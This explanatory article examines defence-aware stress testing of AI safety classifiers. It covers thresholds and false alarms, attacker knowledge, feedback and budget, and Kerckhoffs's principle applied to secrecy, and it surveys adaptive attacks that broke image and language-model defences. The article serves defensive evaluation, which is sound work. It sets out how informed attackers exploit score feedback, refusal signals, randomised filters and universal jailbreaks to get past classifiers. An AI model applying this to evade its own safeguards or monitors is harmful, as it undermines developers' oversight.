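# Defence-aware stress testing of AI safety classifiers

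## What a safety classifier does, and what an attacker can know about it

A safety classifier is a model or rule that checks whether a request to an AI system, the system's answer, or the system's internal activity breaks a policy. AI developers put such classifiers around their large language models to block help with, for example, making chemical weapons or breaking into other people's computers. Some users try to get past them, and developers invite testers to try first. If a classifier has stopped every attack so far, it may be strong, or it may be easy to beat once attackers learn how it works. The developer can't tell which from the failed attacks alone. One way to find out is a defence-aware stress test, in which the developer gives the attacker something that outsiders normally lack, such as design documents or live readings from the classifier, and measures how the attacker's success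 rate changes.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest classifier system at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One attack worked on more than five of the questions, and testers found none that worked on all eight. This is a good result, but how much it shows depends on what the testers knew about the system and what they could learn from each failure.

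### Where the classifier sits

Anthropic's earlier design, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used two classifiers, one on the request and one on the answer as the model produced it. The weak point was that each saw only half of the conversation. An answer can look innocent on its own and be dangerous next to the question it answers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tried a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request, at about 50% more computing cost. Testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in the old arrangement in 695,000 queries; they found 2 in the new one in 226,000. (At the old rate one would have expected about four, so the counts alone are thin evidence of an improvement.)

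A classifier can also use the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that takes these as input. Probes add very little computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. The best probes were about as accurate as a full language model given the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

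Developers often combine a classifier that needs little compute with one that needs more. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) proposes using a probe to screen everything and pass uncertain cases to a language model, and in its experiments the pair did better than either alone. Anthropic's system similarly uses a probe to screen all traffic and sends an exchange to a second classifier when the probe's score is high enough. The final decision uses a weighted sum of the two scores, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the second classifier. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The probe can be set to escalate readily because a needless escalation takes some computing time but goes unnoticed by the user.

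Classifiers are only one layer of defence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards around the company's GPT-6 Astra model, which include the model's trained refusals, system-level classifiers, offline detection and threat disruption. A test of one layer is weak evidence about the others. The main jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, attack the model without the production classifiers, so their results do not measure how often an attacker would get through the whole defence.

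### From a score to a flag

Most classifiers compute a numerical score for an item and flag the item if the score is above a threshold. OpenAI's *Moderation* is the guide to a free service that application developers can use to screen text and images. In one of its examples, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service flags it for violence only.

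A harmless example with invented numbers will serve for the rest. A website wants to keep out adverts for counterfeit tickets. Its filter gives every message a score between 0 and 1 and flags whatever scores above 0.7. The owners try it on 1,000 adverts that they know to be bad and on 10,000 ordinary messages. It catches 950 of the bad adverts, a detection rate of 95%, and wrongly flags 10 of the ordinary messages, a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Moving the threshold changes both figures at once:

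| Threshold | Bad adverts caught, of 1,000 | Ordinary messages wrongly flagged, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 985 | 80 |
| 0.7 | 950 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 820 | 1 |

The filter is the same in all three rows. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 catches 35 more bad adverts and multiplies the false alarms by eight. Whether that is worth it depends heavily on how rare bad adverts are. Suppose the site handles a million messages a day and 100 of them are bad adverts. At 0.7 the filter flags 95 bad adverts and about 1,000 ordinary messages, so more than nine in ten flags are mistakes. At 0.5 it flags 98 or 99 bad adverts and about 8,000 ordinary messages.

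This is why developers of real systems worry so much about false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds with a formula that weighs an error on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Cunningham and colleagues typically fixed the false alarm rate first, by setting the threshold so that a classifier refused 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how well it resisted attack. False alarms also affect some users more than others. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.71% of harmless cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks.

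False-alarm rates also change when the traffic changes. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. In a test on hundreds of synthetic prompts, it caught 94.8% of the bad examples and raised no false alarms. In live use, it flagged people who were only discussing events in the Middle East. A further step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as discussions of the news.

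### Knowledge, feedback and budget

Three things define an attacker. The first is knowledge, which is what the attacker knows about the defence before starting. This can include the classifier's design, the text of the policy, the training data, the weights (the numbers the classifier learned in training) and the threshold. A ticket seller who has read the site's policy may know, for instance, that it covers concerts but not football.

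Feedback is what the attacker learns from each attempt. He may learn nothing, whether the filter blocked the message, which component blocked it, or the score. Suppose the seller posts two drafts and the site blocks both. If he sees only "blocked", he has no reason to prefer one draft to the other, but if he sees scores of 0.93 and 0.74, he knows which draft to keep working on.

An attacker's budget is the attempts, time, money, skill and accounts they have available. A larger budget helps even an attacker who learns nothing from earlier attempts. If each new advert independently has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* adverts gets through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 64% for 20 adverts and 92% for 50. These figures are only a guide, because a seller's adverts tend to resemble each other and so real attempts are seldom independent. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes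 a test that accounts for budget, in which attackers adjust their approach over several turns of conversation. The model counts as successful at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

Who the attacker is can matter more than the number of attempts. Testers in a bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to an earlier two-stage version of Anthropic's system, and no single attack drew near-complete answers to all the target questions. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, meaning single reusable attacks that work on most prohibited requests in a domain, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The experts had more skill and better tools than the bounty hunters, and may also have known more about the system. The outcome alone doesn't show which of these made the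 difference, so it is worth recording knowledge, feedback and budget separately.

### What different attackers see

Researchers commonly group an attacker's knowledge and feedback into a few levels of access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses three. An attacker with full internals has the model's parameters, can observe its internal states and can compute how a small change to the input would alter any of them. An attacker with scores only can submit any input and see the resulting scores, but cannot see the internals. An attacker with the decision only sees the final output without a score. In the ticket case, these attackers would respectively have a copy of the filter, see "0.74" and see "blocked". At all three levels, the paper assumes that the attacker has ample computing power and knows the design, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a defence should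 not depend on the secrecy of its design.

A fourth level is possible below these, at which the attacker sees nothing. The provider does not have to tell users when its system flags an exchange, and offline detection can flag one long after the user has received the answer.

An ordinary customer of a deployed model usually has decision-only access, plus some information about the decision. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers who connect their own software to Claude, a customer whose request is stopped by a classifier receives a marker that the request ended in a refusal, a policy category such as "cyber", and one sentence of explanation, but no score. The customer therefore learns which policy area was at issue, and can also tell a classifier's intervention from a refusal by the model itself, which arrives as normal text. OpenAI's users get vaguer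 signals. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, they may see a slower answer, a notice that an additional check is running, or no content at all. The notice does not by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation, so an attacker who treats every notice as a flag will sometimes be wrong.

OpenAI's moderation service is an exception, because anyone who uses it can read the scores. Developers who rely on it as their application's only filter have to assume that attackers can read them too.

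Invited testers can have much more access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) lists what the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, received for a test of safeguards against biological misuse: unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with certain guardrails removed, OpenAI's internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the monitoring models. The list does not include numerical scores, though a tester may well learn more from a monitor's stated reasons than from a score. OpenAI also switched off account bans for the testers, and it acknowledges that real attackers would have none of these advantages.

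Bans are part of enforcement, the action a provider takes after requests are flagged. Enforcement reduces the number of attempts an attacker can make by penalising failed ones. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 or a later model gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access.

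### Why accuracy is not resistance

The ticket filter's 95% detection rate is an average over 1,000 adverts whose writers were not thinking about the filter, which in some cases did not exist yet. A seller who wants to get past the filter chooses his advert deliberately instead of drawing one at random from that set. Fifty of the thousand scored below 0.7, and if he finds one of them he can post it every day. The filter then detects none of his adverts, although the 95% in the owners' report is still correct. The owners need to know how hard it is to find an advert that gets through, and how much easier it becomes for someone who knows the filter or can see its scores.

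This problem affects the false-alarm rate less. Ordinary users are not trying to trigger the filter, so a representative sample of their messages gives a reasonable estimate until the news changes what they write about.

Published accuracy figures are mostly averages of the same sort. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the data sheet for the moderation model, gives each category a score between 0 and 1 that summarises how well the model separates bad text from harmless text across all thresholds. The score is 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. The outside collections named in the sheet date from 2018 to 2020, so the people who wrote those posts cannot have been trying to get past a classifier from 2024. The scores are useful to an application developer choosing a filter, but they do not measure how well the classifier withstands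 deliberate evasion.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.58% of plainly worded attack requests. They then had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite each request as part of a story, and checked that the rewritten versions still drew harmful answers. The probe missed 42.46% of those. They call this set "adaptive", but the rewriting took a single pass, with no knowledge of the probe and no feedback from it, so the figure reflects very little effort by an attacker. Nasr and colleagues put much more effort into attacking 12 published defences, not all of them classifiers. They picked and tuned an attack for each defence, using large computing resources and, for some, a competition among more than 500 people. Most of the 12 were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the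 12.

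## When a defence depends on secrecy

Nasr and colleagues let their attackers know the design of every defence they attacked. A developer could object that real attackers usually don't know the design, and that keeping it secret is a legitimate part of the defence. Cryptographers have argued about this since the nineteenth century, and they usually assume that the attacker knows everything except a key. A safety classifier has no obvious key, so it isn't immediately clear how much of their reasoning applies.

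### Kerckhoffs's principle

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army's commanders could use among themselves for years. The second, which became known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without causing trouble. He meant that the tables, code dictionaries and machines should not need to be secret. The key, a short piece of information chosen by the correspondents that determines how the system scrambles a message, stays secret. His third requirement is that the correspondents can remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like.

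His reason was practical. Many officers hold the tables, and any of them can lose a copy in battle, so a system that needs secret tables is at risk in every engagement even if nobody is disloyal. Correspondents who lose a key can agree on another, but an army whose tables are captured has to design, print and distribute a new set.

Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) built the same assumption into the mathematics of ciphers: "the enemy knows the system being used". The enemy knows which keys are possible and how likely each one is, but not which one the correspondents picked. When a codebreaker doesn't know the system, as is often the case, Shannon argued that this ignorance can count as part of the key. A codebreaker who can't tell which of three kinds of cipher he faces gives each a probability. That roughly triples the possibilities, a small increase compared with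 the 26! keys (about 4 × 10²⁶) of a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. Shannon called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and thought it realistic in the long run because one must expect the enemy to find out the system.

A large number of possible keys isn't enough, because an attacker may be able to work out the key from messages encrypted with it. Shannon estimated that an attacker usually needs only about 30 letters of intercepted English to identify the key of that letter-replacing cipher.

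Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, stated the principle for computer security and called it "open design". They wrote that the design "should not be secret" and that the mechanisms should rely on "specific, more easily protected, keys or passwords" instead of on attackers' ignorance. Reviewers can then examine the design without endangering the system, and sceptical users can check that the system is good enough for their purposes. Saltzer and Schroeder added that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret.

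"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" records a dissenting view in a footnote, held especially by people used to military security. These dissenters agreed that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance, but they still wanted to keep its design secret because secrecy makes breaking in harder and, especially, makes attackers more likely to be caught. A developer can satisfy both sides on the main point by keeping secret a design that would work nearly as well if it were public.

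### Looking for the key in a classifier

Defenders can rely on a key because they pick it at random from a very large number of possibilities, they can replace it easily, and nothing an attacker learned about the old key helps against the new one. The key also must not leak too quickly in normal use. A classifier has several secrets that defenders might try to use as keys.

The weights have two advantages as a secret. They are numerous and partly random (training usually starts from random numbers), and a provider can keep them on its own servers, which makes them safer from capture than Kerckhoffs's tables. But replacing them may do little to stop an attacker. A second classifier trained on the same examples will have quite different weights but will probably make many of the same mistakes, because the same kinds of example were missing both times. An advert that fooled the first ticket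 filter therefore has a good chance of fooling the second.

The owners of the ticket filter can change its threshold in a second, but they have few values to choose from. If they can tolerate any threshold from 0.50 to 0.90, in steps of 0.01, they have 41 choices, and the lower ones bring many more false alarms. An attacker whose advert scores 0.2 doesn't need to know which threshold they picked, because the advert gets through at all 41.

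The policy text can't be random, because it has to describe what is harmful. If a ticket seller reads a leaked copy and finds that it doesn't cover football, the owners should add it, but that fixes a fault that existed before the leak. The text is also hard to keep secret. The people who label examples need it, outside testers may need it (OpenAI gave its internal guidance to the UK AI Security Institute), and ordinary users need to know roughly what the rules are to follow them.

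The training examples can at least be drawn at random. A provider could write ten times as many examples as it needs and train each new classifier on a fresh random tenth. A thief who stole the current tenth would learn which kinds of request have many examples and which have few. That knowledge would be only partly out of date after the next draw, because random samples from one pool resemble each other and any gap in the pool appears in every sample.

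A provider can also hide the fact that a filter exists at all. Shannon put methods of this sort, such as invisible ink, in a separate class of "concealment systems", and left them out of his theory as mainly a psychological problem. The secret is a single yes or no, and a filter that blocks messages gives it away the first time it blocks one. It lasts longer if the classifier never visibly acts. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, compares a pit hidden under leaves with a hidden camera. A trespasser who falls into the pit, or sees a friend fall, knows where it is from then on, whereas the camera can film a hundred trespassers without any of them noticing. Offline detection resembles the camera, as long as the provider doesn't expose it by what it does next. (A user who loses his account an hour after a request can guess the rest.)

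Which component blocked a request is an even smaller secret. If the block could have come from a request classifier, an answer classifier or the model's own refusal, there are three possibilities, and the right one changes from attempt to attempt. The provider doesn't choose which component blocks a request, so it can't replace this secret. Withholding it may still slow down an attacker, who won't know which component to work on.

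Fresh randomness at each decision is the closest thing to a secret key. Suppose the ticket site has five different filters and picks one at random for every advert. Nobody can steal the choice in advance, but the seller can succeed without knowing it. If his advert gets past only one of the five filters, it has a one in five chance of getting through each time he posts it. If he posts it ten times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An advert that gets past all five always gets through. Adding filters helps only if adverts that beat one usually fail against the others, and if the site limits repeat posting. Several image-recognition defences relied on randomness, and attackers who took it into account broke them.

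None of these can serve as a key, because a classifier's honest users hold no secret that attackers lack. Shannon observed that the key is the only thing the rightful reader of a message knows and the codebreaker doesn't. A classifier's honest users type into the same box as the attackers, so the classifier has to tell the two apart by what they write. (A password could tell them apart, but it would protect the system without making the classifier any stronger.) Under a strict reading of Kerckhoffs's principle, a classifier must work against attackers who know everything about it. That standard is very demanding, and it is more useful to ask how much worse a classifier does when a particular secret gets out.

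### Measuring the dependence

Let S(K, F, B) be the attack success rate of an attacker with knowledge K, feedback F and budget B, and let k be one fact that this attacker doesn't yet know, such as the wording of the policy. The access effect of k is

S(K + k, F, B) − S(K, F, B).

The access effect of a piece of information k (not a standard term) is the rise in the success rate when the attacker learns k and nothing else changes. For an item of feedback f, the corresponding difference is S(K, F + f, B) − S(K, F, B). The larger the access effect of k, the more the defence relies on k staying secret.

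Two equally skilled groups of attackers test each of two hypothetical filters. Both groups have the same time and number of attempts, but only one has the filter's design document.

| | Without the document | With the document | Access effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 2% | 60% | 58 points |
| Filter B | 40% | 42% | 2 points |

Filter A depends on secrecy. Filter B doesn't, but that is no compliment, since it is weak whether or not the document leaks. (With 100 attempts per group, chance alone would often produce a gap of several points, so B's effect is hard to tell from zero.)

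If *p* is the chance that the attackers have the document, A lets through 2 + 58*p* per cent of attacks on average and B lets through 40 + 2*p* per cent. A is therefore the better defence unless *p* is above about 0.68, even though it depends more on secrecy. Neither is good enough to guard anything dangerous, and both the success rate and the access effect are needed to see why. A good enough filter might let through 2% of attacks when the attackers lack the document and 3% when they have it.

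The access effect also depends on the budget. Suppose attackers without the document reach 2% against filter A after 100 attempts but 60% after 10,000, because by then they have worked out most of the document's contents. Attackers with the document reach 60% after 100 attempts and 62% after 10,000. The access effect is 58 points at the small budget and 2 points at the large one. Without the document, attackers need about 9,900 more attempts to reach 60%, and how much of an obstacle that is depends on the attacker.

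Saltzer and Schroeder call this quantity the "work factor", the effort needed to get round a mechanism, and compare it with the attacker's resources. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, four-letter passwords. That might be enough against a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second. They warn that the work factor of many protection mechanisms can't be calculated so neatly, because attackers can defeat them only indirectly, for instance by searching for a mistake, and it is very hard to estimate reliably how long that will take. The same is true of a classifier, so somebody has to attack it to measure the effort required.

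How much a fact helps an attacker also depends on what they already have. The policy text may help a lot if they get no feedback, but little if they can see scores and would find the gaps anyway. The access effects of two facts therefore needn't add up to the effect of learning both.

### "A safeguard that needs secrecy is no safeguard"

Computer security has a slogan that there is no security through obscurity. The strongest form of it for classifiers would be that a safeguard that needs secrecy is no safeguard. Written out as an argument, it runs:

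1. The safeguard stops attackers only as long as they do not know some fact k.
2. Attackers will learn k.
3. Once they have learned it, the developer cannot restore the protection by putting a new secret in its place.
4. A safeguard that will stop working for good is no safeguard.
5. Therefore this safeguard is no safeguard.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1 only describes the kind of defence at issue. A large access effect is good evidence for this premise, though it is rarely exactly true. Even filter A stops 40% of attacks by people who have the document. The other premises are more doubtful.

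Premise 2 was close to certain for an army whose officers carried the tables into battle. Far fewer people hold a copy of a provider's classifier, but attackers can also learn about it by testing it. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, uses this kind of learning to explain why computer experts distrust secrecy and soldiers value it. A hidden defence works well against a first attack but badly if attackers can easily probe it many times and learn from each attempt, as they can with firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms. In a message to the Full Disclosure mailing list, Swire wrote that he was asking how far Kerckhoffs's assumption generalises.

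A public chatbot is more like the firewall than the military base, since a probe takes only a few seconds. Enforcement makes it somewhat more like the base, because an attacker may lose an account by probing. How much difference this makes depends on how soon the provider notices and how easily the attacker can open another account. Attackers also talk to each other, so when one succeeds, premise 2 can become true for all of them.

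Swire's 2001 draft proposes rotation as a counter to premise 3. The owner of the pit can fill it in and dig another somewhere else, so a trespasser's map of the old pits no longer helps him. For a classifier, rotation means regularly deploying a new version that fails on different inputs, and retraining on the same examples may well not produce one. A developer can check by testing the new version with every attack that beat the old one. If most of them still work, the new version shares most of the old one's known weaknesses. Even if they all fail, someone still has to test the new version with new attacks.

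Kerckhoffs was wary of relying on rotation even for ciphers, where it plainly works. He insisted that correspondents be able to change the key, but warned against counting on them to do so during the upheavals of a long military campaign. A provider has the same problem if it plans to replace its classifier every month but manages it only twice a year.

Premise 4 is false as it stands, because delaying an attacker can be valuable. Kerckhoffs's opponents argued that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes the enemy that long to break is good enough. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay sensitive for much longer, such as a besieged commander's report to the army coming to relieve him. He added that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every later message in the same key.

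Both replies apply fairly strongly to classifiers. Instructions for making a weapon remain useful for years after the system releases them, and a universal jailbreak works on the next request with little further effort. The delay that secrecy provides is therefore most useful to a developer who uses it to find and fix the weakness before an attacker finds it.

Secrecy also makes attacks harder, which may deter some people from trying. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* provides evidence for this from ordinary software. It compares attacks on flaws after full disclosure with attacks after limited disclosure, and finds that full disclosure made a first attack more likely, sped up the spread of attacks and increased the share of targets they reached. A published flaw is much closer to a working attack than a design document is, so publishing a classifier's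 design would probably have a smaller effect. The protection against unskilled attackers is also fragile, because it can end as soon as a skilled one posts a universal jailbreak for others to copy.

A developer shouldn't count on a secret for longer than attackers need to learn it, and that may not be long where probing is easy. This weaker conclusion holds up against the objections, but I expect few people would defend the stronger one once it is set out as above.

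### Would publication help the defenders?

Critics of secrecy usually add that openness improves systems because more people look for flaws. In his model, Swire weighs this benefit against the help that disclosure gives attackers. He calls it the open-source case when disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, and the military case when the reverse is true. When disclosure helps both sides substantially, he calls it information sharing, and when it helps neither substantially, he calls it the public domain.

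The open-source view assumes that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, improves the design, and spreads good defences to others who need them. Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when many separate parties run the system, there is no way to inform only the friendly ones, and no authority can make them install a fix. A company that runs a classifier on its own servers can install the fix itself and show the design to testers it chooses, so it gains less from publication. A classifier that anyone can download is closer to the open-source case, because many developers run their own copies, nobody can make them update, and attackers have a copy anyway.

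Whether testers benefit more than attackers is partly a mathematical question. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), starts from models of how software becomes more reliable. A large system has many flaws, and testers tend to find the easy ones first. If developers fix each flaw as testers find it, the chance of a failure in the next hour after *t* hours of testing is roughly *c*/*t*, where *c* depends on the quality of the original code.

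If hiding the code from everyone makes every flaw λ times harder to find, *t* hours of testing achieve only as much as *t*/λ hours with the code. The remaining flaws would then produce failures at a rate of λ*c*/*t* for an attacker who had the code. Attackers without it find flaws λ times more slowly, so the two factors cancel and the rate is *c*/*t* again. This is the same rate as if everyone had the code, so opening the system helps attack and defence equally.

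The result changes if one side has access and the other doesn't. With *c* = 1, 1,000 hours of testing and λ = 10, the chance that an attacker finds a flaw in a given hour is:

| | Attackers have access | Attackers lack access |
|---|---|---|
| Testers had access | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Testers lacked access | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

Anderson works out the best case for the defence, in which only the testers have access. The same formula gives the worst case, in which a developer tests without access and the design then leaks. If the testers had access, the attackers' rate after a leak is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, which is a strong argument for giving testers inside access even if the developer means to keep the design secret. The gain shrinks if testing with access is only a small part of the total. Anderson notes that tens of thousands of outside testers soon outweigh a few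 dozen insiders, even with λ as high as 100.

Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, recalls that some readers took his theorem for a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. But the theorem describes an ideal world, and a learned classifier is some way from that. The proof assumes that developers remove the flaws they find without bringing any back. Retraining doesn't guarantee this, because a classifier that learns to catch one attack may start to miss another.

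Classifiers may also have too many rare flaws for testing to find enough of them. In Anderson's extreme example, a system has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one of them. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, and the chance that the attacker's is among them is about 1 in 1,000. There are practically endless ways to phrase a request, so a developer who patches attacks one at a time could easily end up in this position, whether or not the design is public.

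Publishing a classifier's design doesn't guarantee scrutiny, either. Anderson points out that the assurance one can have in a component depends on how much scrutiny it actually gets. If no competent reviewers examine the design, publishing it helps only attackers.

### Secrecy as one layer

The owners of the filter that goes from 2% to 3% can keep the design document private without relying on its secrecy. A leak would do little harm, and until then attackers have to work without the document. Filter A depends almost entirely on secrecy, so its owners need a plan for when the document leaks. A developer should measure the success rate when attackers know the design, even if a leak seems unlikely, because that rate distinguishes the two cases.

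A single leak can also weaken several layers of defence that seem separate, if they rely on the same secret. Suppose attacks have to get past two filters and each independently lets through 10%, so 1% get past both. If both filters follow the same policy document, and a leak of that document raises each figure to 60%, then 36% get past both.

Secrecy is probably most useful as a layer of defence when it hides how attacks are detected. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can get at the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, which the owner will notice. They also mention a suggestion to plant apparent flaws in a system and watch for people who try to exploit them, which works only if attackers don't know which flaws are fake. A provider that keeps secret what triggers its offline review gets a similar benefit, because attackers can't practise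 without risking their accounts. However, the provider detects some attacks only after the answer has gone out, which is too late to withhold a dangerous one.

When a company keeps a defence secret, outsiders cannot check the design for themselves or easily tell why it is secret. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* distinguishes the security motive from the competitive one, and a company may well have both. If the company claims that secrecy protects the public, it can support the claim by publishing the success rates with and without the secret, without revealing the secret itself.

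## What makes a stress test defence-aware

To find out how much a defence relies on secrecy, a developer has to give attackers the design document. The attackers then have to change their attacks in response to it, and they need enough time and skill to do that well. Published tests often lack one of these elements, including some tests that their designers call adaptive.

### Four tests that are easy to confuse

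In a static test, testers replay a fixed collection of attacks. The owners of the ticket filter might run it on 500 counterfeit adverts that sellers posted last year.

A generic automated attack is a program that generates attempts against any system the testers choose. It may use feedback, for instance by keeping the drafts with the lowest scores, so the adverts it produces can be specific to this filter. But the testers don't adapt its search method to the filter. If the filter adds random noise to every score, the program will often keep the wrong draft, and it may fail even though the noise makes the filter no better at recognising bad adverts.

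A transferred attack is developed against one system and then used against another, the target. It works if the two systems share a weakness. The first system may be an unrelated product or a copy that the attackers built to resemble the target. Building a copy requires some knowledge of the target.

To redesign an attack, testers study the particular defence, form an idea of why it might fail and build an attack based on that idea. If the attack fails, they try to find out why and build another.

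| Test | What testers change for this defence | What a failed attack shows |
|---|---|---|
| Static replay | Nothing | The defence stops these particular attacks |
| Generic automated attack | The target, but not the search method | This program, with these settings, found no way through |
| Transferred attack | Little or nothing | The defence doesn't share the weakness of the other system |
| Redesigned attack | The attack itself | These testers found no way through with this budget |

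Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) used several of these in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. They used an automated framework called RobustJudge to test language models that grade other models' answers. Eight of their 15 attacks made fixed changes to an answer and needed no feedback. The other seven were automated searches with a fixed number of steps. For some of these, the testers ran the search against a different model, then tried the result on the target.

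The strongest attack in the translation task was a fixed one. In 94.55% of cases, it raised the grade by more than any change in quality could justify. Attacks found by searches that used another model's internals transferred poorly. A more elaborate attack is therefore not always stronger, although these searches might have done better with more steps.

Li and colleagues also tried a commercial grading service from Alibaba, whose defences they didn't know. Attacks from the earlier experiments barely changed its grades, and a search guided by the service's own grades didn't raise them reliably either. The testers then changed the attack once more, and the grades for the same flawed answer rose substantially. They tried this on only one answer, so the result doesn't show how often the attack works. But testers who had stopped before that last change would have reported that the service withstood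 an attack aimed specifically at it.

### What image detectors taught researchers

Testing with informed attackers developed in research on adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting such pictures against three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but doesn't have the trained detector or the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters.

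Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against zero-knowledge attackers. Perfect-knowledge attackers beat all ten. Five gave no extra protection against them, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One detector was a network trained to put altered images into an extra class. On pictures of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the images made by zero-knowledge attackers. Perfect-knowledge attackers evaded it every time, and had to alter the images only about 10% more than they would have without a detector.

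Testers who know how a detector works may still need to design a new attack for it. Another detector classifies each image 30 times, switching off a random part of the network each time, and flags the image if the answers vary too much. On the digits, it caught 96% of images made with two older attacks and 75% of those made with a stronger attack by someone unaware of the detector. Carlini and Wagner then attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked, using the approach that had beaten earlier detectors, and it still caught 60% of the images. They investigated, found that the approach suited this detector badly, and used the same knowledge to design a new attack, which succeeded 98% of the time.

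A tester with little time may never get as far as designing attacks around the defence. If the owners of the ticket filter give someone a 60-page design document and an hour to beat the filter, that person will spend most of the hour reading. A team that receives the document and then replays last year's adverts has run a static test, even if its report calls the test defence-aware.

*Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) used the labels "defense-unaware" and "defense-aware" when it compared a new detector with Carlini and Wagner's results. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences that researchers tested with adaptive, or defence-aware, attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

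Tramèr and colleagues showed that the tests were still too weak by getting past all thirteen defences they picked from leading machine-learning conferences, substantially reducing the accuracy that the original papers claimed. Those papers had all claimed that their defences withstood attackers who knew the design and weights, so the new attackers had no advantage in knowledge. They didn't need new techniques either. They found that researchers commonly reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering how to change it for the new one, which makes it a transferred attack even if the original paper calls it adaptive.

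Sometimes the fault was hard to see. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the designers of one defence "seemed to have done everything right", and they initially expected it to survive. The defence used a separate detector for each type of object. The designers' attack tried to fool all the detectors, when it only needed to fool one. Correcting this reduced the share of attacked images that the defence handled properly from 30% to 11%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Another defence randomly hid parts of each image. An attack that didn't properly allow for the randomness left the classifier 35% accurate, and one that averaged over 40 random choices reduced its accuracy to 15%.

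The attack on the first of these defences never reduced its accuracy to zero, so the testers needed other grounds for deciding when to stop. They argued that both the defence and their attack were simple, which left less room for hidden mistakes. They also applied standard checks that Carlini and others set out in 2019. Giving the attack more steps and more random starting points lowered the defence's accuracy by only one more percentage point. This is good evidence that the attack had reached its limit, but weaker evidence that no other attack would do better.

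*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the history of these defences as a cycle in which researchers propose them and adaptive attackers break them. It adds another case from 2018, in which adaptive attacks beat seven of nine defences accepted at a single conference. However, it also reports that adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacks during training, has held up. This method works poorly for large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary images, but it shows that a defence can at least partly withstand an informed attack.

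### How much recent tests told the attacker

The scale in Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, has three levels for attackers on language models. A defence-unaware attacker doesn't know that there is a defence. A defence-aware attacker knows that a defence of a certain kind is active, but not the exact rule it applies. A rule-aware attacker knows the rule and can redesign the attack around it. (As this article uses the term, a test with either of the last two attackers is defence-aware.)

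AlcaTRAz inserts punctuation into a user's request before the model reads it, to disrupt the wording that jailbreaks rely on. It never decides whether a request breaks a policy, so it isn't a safety classifier, but the scale works equally well for safety classifiers.

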